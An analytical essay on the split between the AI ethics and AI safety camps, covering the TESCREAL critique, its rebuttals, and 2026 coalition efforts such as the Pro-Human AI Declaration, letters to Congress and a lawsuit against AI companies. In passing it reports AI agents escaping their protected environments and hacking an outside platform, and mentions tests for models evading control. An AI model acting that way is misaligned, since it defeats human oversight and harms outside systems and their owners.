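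This rule might seem to forbid almost anything, since people can always imagine a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Critics can still question how reliable such guesses are. Price has a good argument against silencing people who worry about extinction, but he wants one community to deal with both kinds of risk and doesn't explain how to divide a budget between them.

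### The case against TESCREAL

Showing that nobody loses attention would not satisfy Gebru and Torres, because their main objection is to what the safety camp is trying to achieve. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while working with Gebru and, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, while editing a series of articles on eugenics. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, criticises the idea but gives useful short definitions of its seven parts:

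| Part of the acronym | What it means |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" mind |
| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
| Rationalism | A community, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to reason and decide better |
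| Effective altruism | A community that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as it can |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

Gebru and Torres published their main paper on the subject in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they begin by arguing that engineers can test a system with a specific purpose but can't properly test "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for safety, because nobody has defined what it is supposed to do. They therefore ask why so many organisations treat building AGI as an obvious goal, and they find the answer in twentieth-century eugenics.

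Transhumanism is part of their history. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word in 1957, was a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the paper distinguishes a first wave of eugenics, which tried to control who had children, from a second wave that looks to genetic engineering and other new technology. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, a later defence of the idea, Torres calls transhumanism "eugenics on steroids", because eugenicists wanted to perfect the human species and transhumanists want to go beyond it.

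Torres then traces personal ties between the movements. Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both took part in the extropian movement. Yudkowsky later founded rationalism and worked with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a founder of longtermism, whose Oxford institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was an early effective altruist. Gebru and Torres say that discriminatory attitudes from eugenics remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, these people build systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

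If that is right, an ethics researcher who works with safety researchers is helping the movement that caused the trouble. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page of links, applies the TESCREAL label to a $665 million donation to the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the letter calling for a pause. Torres told Religion News Service, in *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), that the conflict between "doomers" and accelerationists is a family dispute. Häggström reports that, on this view, safety researchers who call for a slowdown will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they have solved alignment.

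Longtermism makes the worry more serious. If a trillion people could live in the future provided humanity survives, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth a million lives on average. Someone who took this calculation literally might accept a great deal of harm to people alive today. Torres argues that longtermists would consider it a worse tragedy if trillions of future people were never born than if the eight billion people now living died, and asks what longtermists would refuse to do if they thought the result would be paradise.

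### The replies

Brennan partly agrees. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else. An outsider might not notice these assumptions without a name for them. Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything except liberal democracy.

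Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the beliefs as if they held them all. Effective altruists often worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other planets. Longtermists also don't usually act on their strangest arguments. Many treat reasoning from tiny probabilities as a paradox to solve, and large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people.

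Brennan thinks the real dispute is over whether the danger exists, the factual question that Bristow and colleagues describe. That dispute explains most of the disagreement about priorities, but philosophy still matters in deciding what to build. Two people who both see a 5 per cent chance of disaster may disagree about whether to take the risk, because one counts trillions of future digital minds among the benefits.

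James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied from the left. They share some of the criticisms of these philosophies and of Silicon Valley's elites. But they say that Gebru and Torres ignore the progressive wing of each philosophy, and that condemning them all discourages the left from thinking about future technology when it urgently needs to. They were still criticising the acronym in late 2025, on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*. They also call the argument a conspiracy theory, which is unfair, since Torres relies mainly on friendships, jobs and writings that the people involved have never hidden.

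Torres has answered that the label was never meant for everyone, and says in a "TESCREAL FAQ" that effective altruists who work only on global poverty or animal welfare do not count. The later defence applies a stricter test, under which a person belongs only if they think humanity ought to create one or more posthuman species. This test excludes a safety researcher who fears AI and does not want a posthuman future, so it concedes much of Brennan's point.

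Torres still insists that the leading doomers and accelerationists want nearly the same thing, and compares Yudkowsky with the accelerationist Gil Verdon. Both hope that superintelligent beings will spread across the galaxy. Torres says the only significant difference is that Yudkowsky wants these beings to share human values, so that people like him can survive, but that difference is considerable because people's lives depend on it.

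### Whether the history is right, and whether it matters

Torres's history is sound for a small group of founders and organisations but less convincing about everybody else. Torres cites no survey for the claim that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. One reader, also without citing a survey, replied with a guess that fewer than 20 per cent of technology workers are transhumanists.

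The claim that racist and other discriminatory attitudes persist needs evidence about people working now, which the history of their ideas cannot provide. DAIR's page links to an article on how eugenics shaped statistics, yet ethics researchers routinely use statistics to detect discrimination. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on an effective altruist forum, applies the same method to Gebru and Torres, tracing their rhetoric to twentieth-century arguments about Christian millennial beliefs. This history doesn't refute their argument, just as transhumanism's roots in eugenics don't refute the case for AI risk.

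Even if Torres is right about what Yudkowsky ultimately wants, cooperation could still make sense, because people often work with others whose larger aims they reject. In a public debate in June 2023, Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, joined the accelerationist Yann LeCun in arguing against the claim that AI poses an existential risk. She could do so without sharing his hopes for the technology.

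Trust is a harder problem. Häggström used to think it absurd to group the safety camp with the accelerationists, as Torres does, but he now sees some support for that view in the behaviour of AI companies, whose leaders signed the extinction statement and carried on racing. Ethics researchers have good reason to be wary of allies who work for these companies or depend on their money. They have less reason to be wary of campaigners who are trying to stop the companies. Safety researchers have grounds for mistrust too. Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton's ranking of the risks but omitting his call for urgent action on bias and discrimination.

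Häggström suggests that the safety camp should talk less about longtermism. People don't need to care about the distant future to be alarmed that AI might kill them and their families within years, and appeals to future generations can make the danger sound remote. Talking less about longtermism would probably help with the public. But Häggström still thinks the longtermist argument is valid, and some critics already suspect the safety camp of hiding its aims. They could fairly complain if its members held the same beliefs and merely stopped mentioning them. It would be better to admit the belief and explain which proposals don't depend on it.

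According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky wants a halt until researchers know how to align a superintelligence with human values. They could campaign for the same ban now, but they would become opponents if anyone solved the alignment problem.

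## Shared policies and joint campaigns

A joint campaign by Torres and Yudkowsky would rest on what constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas proposed that the two camps look for more such agreements.

### How such an agreement works

Stix and Maas think the method suits cases where people need to act but are unlikely to settle their dispute soon. The parties leave the underlying question open and agree only on what to do. Governments with very different philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights this way.

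The ethics and safety camps could support a shared policy without changing their minds or merging. For that policy, they would set aside their disputes about how much uncertainty is tolerable before governments act, and about whether the failures of present systems show on a small scale what more capable ones might do. Safety researchers would not need to persuade ethics researchers that machines could take over, but they could not insist on writing that belief into the agreed text.

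Stix and Maas suggest that ethics researchers and longtermists could both support limits on tools that steer people's behaviour. Ethics researchers object to surveillance and manipulation today, while some longtermists fear that a future generation could use such tools to fix its own values in place indefinitely. Stix and Maas also suggest joint work on military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing research that others might misuse.

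Stix and Maas want the AI ethics and AI safety camps to hurry because lawmakers may come to treat a divided field as a set of competing interest groups. Their historical example only partly supports this. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-missile defences helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. But Stix and Maas attribute that success partly to a high level of consensus on concrete goals, and those scientists all believed that nuclear war was possible, whereas the AI camps disagree about whether the central danger exists.

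An agreement of this kind may break suddenly when the technology changes, because the parties never worked out the limits of their agreement. It may come too early and cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Or the parties may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything and still discourages further argument. To avoid this, Stix and Maas recommend agreeing on something as specific as a certification scheme with named tests.

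### An easier policy and two harder ones

Ethics and safety researchers may both support a law requiring outside evaluators to test AI models before companies use or sell them. An ethics researcher may want it because a woman with an unfairly low credit limit cannot inspect the lender's system, and the lender has little reason to look for discrimination it would have to pay for. A safety researcher may want it because a company racing its rivals has little reason to look for signs that its model will evade control.

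The ethics and safety camps both distrust companies' accounts of their own products. The *Press* page of the AI Now Institute, a research group in the ethics camp, quotes Alli Finn, who works there, on a proposed climate pledge for AI that lets signatories choose their own steps: "We can't trust them to grade their own homework." In September 2026, safety groups told the Senate much the same about model testing.

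The agreement becomes harder to maintain once someone has to specify the tests. An evaluator needs data on real applicants to find out whether a lender treats women worse than equally qualified men. Testing whether a model can break out of a sealed environment requires access to the model itself, preferably before the developer's own staff start using it. A law limited to the most advanced models would not cover a lender's simple scoring software, nor would a law on lending decisions cover a model that is never released outside the laboratory. Specific agreements, which Stix and Maas recommend, are therefore more useful but harder to reach. Some ethics writers would not want such an agreement because they regard audits as a ritual or a trap for reformers.

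A ban on superintelligence is harder to campaign for jointly because its value depends on whether superintelligence is a real prospect, which is disputed. An evaluation law that includes tests for bias can still benefit people who think loss of control is imaginary. But people who think superintelligence is a marketing term gain nothing from prohibiting it, and may feel that a ban endorses the marketing.

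Even on joint campaigns, the ethics and safety camps don't divide cleanly. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), Torres attacks AI companies for deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. The safety researcher David Krueger, in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026), wants a halt because, he says, "We just don't know how to build it safely". Torres and Krueger could sign the same petition, but Gebru, who thinks talk of existential risk is overblown, would have less reason to.

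One argument for limiting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is that nobody can recall them after release, so a dangerous one would stay in circulation. But outside researchers can examine an open model without the developer's permission, and limits could leave the technology in the hands of the few companies that ethics researchers already distrust. The organisers of the year's main joint statements left the subject out.

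### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

On 4 March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), after drafting workshops and a meeting in New Orleans in January. Several of its 33 principles come from the safety camp, including off-switches for powerful systems and a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Others deal with harms that already exist. The signatories want companies to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal users, label AI-generated content and give people power over their personal data. They also want criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

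None of the 33 principles contains the words "bias" or "discrimination", the subjects AI ethics is best known for. In a separate statement, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, added some of what the principles lacked. It called for civil rights protections, collective bargaining and a say for workers in how companies develop AI, and warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable.

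The Declaration has 908 individual signatories and the backing of 313 organisations. The signatories include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The launch announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), lists teachers' and actors' unions, evangelical leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen.

The political breadth is impressive, but unions, churches and consumer groups are not the AI ethics camp. The ten supporting organisations Hardin names do not include AI Now, DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League or Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. They may still be on the full list, which is much longer. Hardin does name Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, who co-founded AI Now, so at least one prominent person from the ethics side signed.

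The signatories' commitment is also rather loose. The Future of Life Institute says they agree with "the spirit" of the principles. This probably made it easier for Bannon and Rice to sign the same document, but an organisation can endorse the spirit of a superintelligence ban and later oppose every bill that contains one.

### Two letters to Congress

A letter opposing a federal AI bill brought the camps closer together. On 18 June, more than 130 signatories urged congressional leaders to reject the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would bar states from regulating AI development for three years. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists AI Now and Data & Society as signatories, along with the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on catastrophic risk.

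Supporters of the draft said that states could still regulate how companies deploy AI. The signatories answered that this distinction does not hold in practice. If a state tells a company that its model may not explain how to build a bioweapon, the company has to change how it trains the model. The same is true if a state bans algorithms that refuse loans on the basis of race. Companies could therefore challenge almost any rule about an AI system's behaviour as a rule about development, and the cost of fighting them might deter a state attorney general from bringing a case. Bioweapons and biased loans both support this argument, so the signatories did not have to agree on which was worse, which is very close to what Stix and Maas had in mind.

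The signatories called the draft's proposals on audits legitimate, but would not accept an override of state law in return. By contrast, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that AI safety groups favoured what is apparently the same bill. Under that bill, licensed outside organisations would audit the developers of the most advanced models, with a penalty of $1 million per violation. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) stressed the need for federal legislation after the government used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw a model.

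People can agree that outside audits are a good idea and still take opposite sides on a bill that requires them. But the dispute was not simply between the ethics and safety camps. In *Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations*, Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute also attacked the attempt to stop states from regulating AI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government instead of by AI companies, and for mandatory, independent audits of advanced models, including models that companies only use internally. They also wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could add to. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, Consumer Reports, Common Cause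 and Public Citizen.

Eight of the 20 organisations had also signed the June letter. AI Now and Data & Society had not moved with them:

| Organisation | June letter | September letter | November lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now | Yes | No | No |
| Data & Society | Yes | No | No |
| DAIR | No | No | No |
| Algorithmic Justice League | No | No | No |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
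| Future of Life Institute | No | Yes | No |
| Public Citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The September text may be part of the reason. Its signatories affirmed that advanced AI systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and the text does not mention discrimination, surveillance or working conditions. An ethics organisation that supported every policy in the letter would still have had to endorse the belief it disputes, which an incompletely theorized agreement should avoid. It may also be that the organisers never asked. But anyone who wants those signatures next time could start by deleting the sentence about catastrophic and existential risks.

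### The lawsuit

On 12 November, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the filing. The other would stop them from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

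The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices they call unlawful, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident from July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their protected environments and hacked an outside platform. The plaintiffs say OpenAI took days to find out. They then quote years of warnings by the defendant companies' own leaders and agree with them.

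The plaintiffs treat those warnings as a confession, but Gebru regards them as advertising. Six weeks before the filing, in an interview introduced by Goodman (2026) in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she said that Musk, Altman and Amodei were marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. Yet the suit also tries to hold AI companies liable under existing law, which she wants.

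The hacking incidents are a more promising basis for agreement, though people in the two camps explain them differently. Boyan Milanov of AI Now blames companies for neglecting standard cybersecurity. Krueger thinks such incidents are to be expected when developers understand their systems so poorly. Both explanations make the companies responsible, but Milanov's supports an order to improve security, while only Krueger's gives a court much reason to freeze capabilities.

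### Doubts in both camps

Gebru's main fear is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. These are good reasons to distrust the executives, but weaker reasons to distrust the campaigners, who told the Senate that companies should not write their own safety rules and included a principle against regulatory capture in the Declaration.

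AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separates real safety concerns from what the institute calls "unsubstantiated extinction claims". In October, AI Now and the media organisation More Perfect Union held a People's AI Assembly in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani spoke about data centres and public control of AI. An organisation can sign one letter with the Alliance for Secure AI and still put most of its effort into working with partners like these.

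Deciding whom to ally with is harder. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, signed the Declaration, and five days after its launch Governor Ron DeSantis directed Florida's agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on harm from AI companions. A group that defends immigrants or abortion rights may reasonably refuse to join a "pro-human movement" with Bannon. On the other hand, the Declaration condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, so the TESCREAL label fits this campaign poorly. A group that refuses to join the movement could still sign some joint letters, since people can oppose the same clause in a bill without sharing an identity.

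Safety advocates have their own worries, the first being that a broad programme would dilute the effort to prevent extinction. Yudkowsky, who sees preventing extinction and making bank loans fair as different projects, would be wary of a programme with 33 principles. If Krueger is right that only a halt would be enough, audits could use up political support and leave the main danger in place. The record so far is mildly reassuring. The September signatories called their demands a "minimum threshold", and two months later two of them went to court for a freeze.

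A coalition can also tie AI safety to one political party. Most of the September letter's signatories outside the safety camp were consumer, technology-policy and pro-democracy groups, and the Institute for Family Studies was the only clearly conservative one. The Declaration runs much less risk of this because of partners such as Bannon and the talk-show host Glenn Beck, but they are also the partners most likely to keep ethics organisations away.

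Safety groups have also put their names to some poorly supported arguments. To show that AI is "already producing" biased hiring, the June letter cited a 2018 news story about a tool that Amazon had scrapped. The November plaintiffs write that the companies put intolerably high odds on extreme devastation, including the death of everyone on Earth, but the figure they cite from Amodei is a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include much less severe outcomes. Such lapses are common in advocacy, and neither destroys the case it supports. But safety researchers have spent years asking people to take their probabilities seriously, so they have more to lose than most from using probabilities carelessly.

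### What the campaigns have achieved

The clearest victories came before these campaigns, and each blocked a proposal. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Congress dropped a similar provision from the annual defence bill after state legislators, attorneys general and members of the public objected. When *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported on the lawsuit in November 2026, Congress had still not regulated AI. The June signatories had therefore avoided the override they feared, though it is unclear how much their letter contributed.

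The September signatories have achieved less so far. Thirteen days after the signatories asked for binding rules, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on outside safety checks that had no mandatory timetable and no sanctions. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 69 per cent of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The institute has also budgeted up to $8 million for a related advertising campaign, but the Declaration has not yet led to a law.

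Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the lawsuit and no response from any defendant by 13 November. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had already reported lawyers' doubts about suits of this kind. A separate lawsuit accuses several of the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Litigation can still have effects before a judgment. OpenAI said it paused training its most capable models after Florida's attorney general asked a court in September to bar new ones without outside oversight. However, that case was brought by a state, not a coalition.

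Groups can oppose a bill together more easily than they can agree on what to put in one. The opponents of the Great American AI Act could each object for their own reasons, as long as they all wanted it defeated. The Democrats who won control of Congress in November want to regulate AI. If they draft an audit law, someone will have to decide whether auditors check for bias in lending, AI agents escaping human control, or both.
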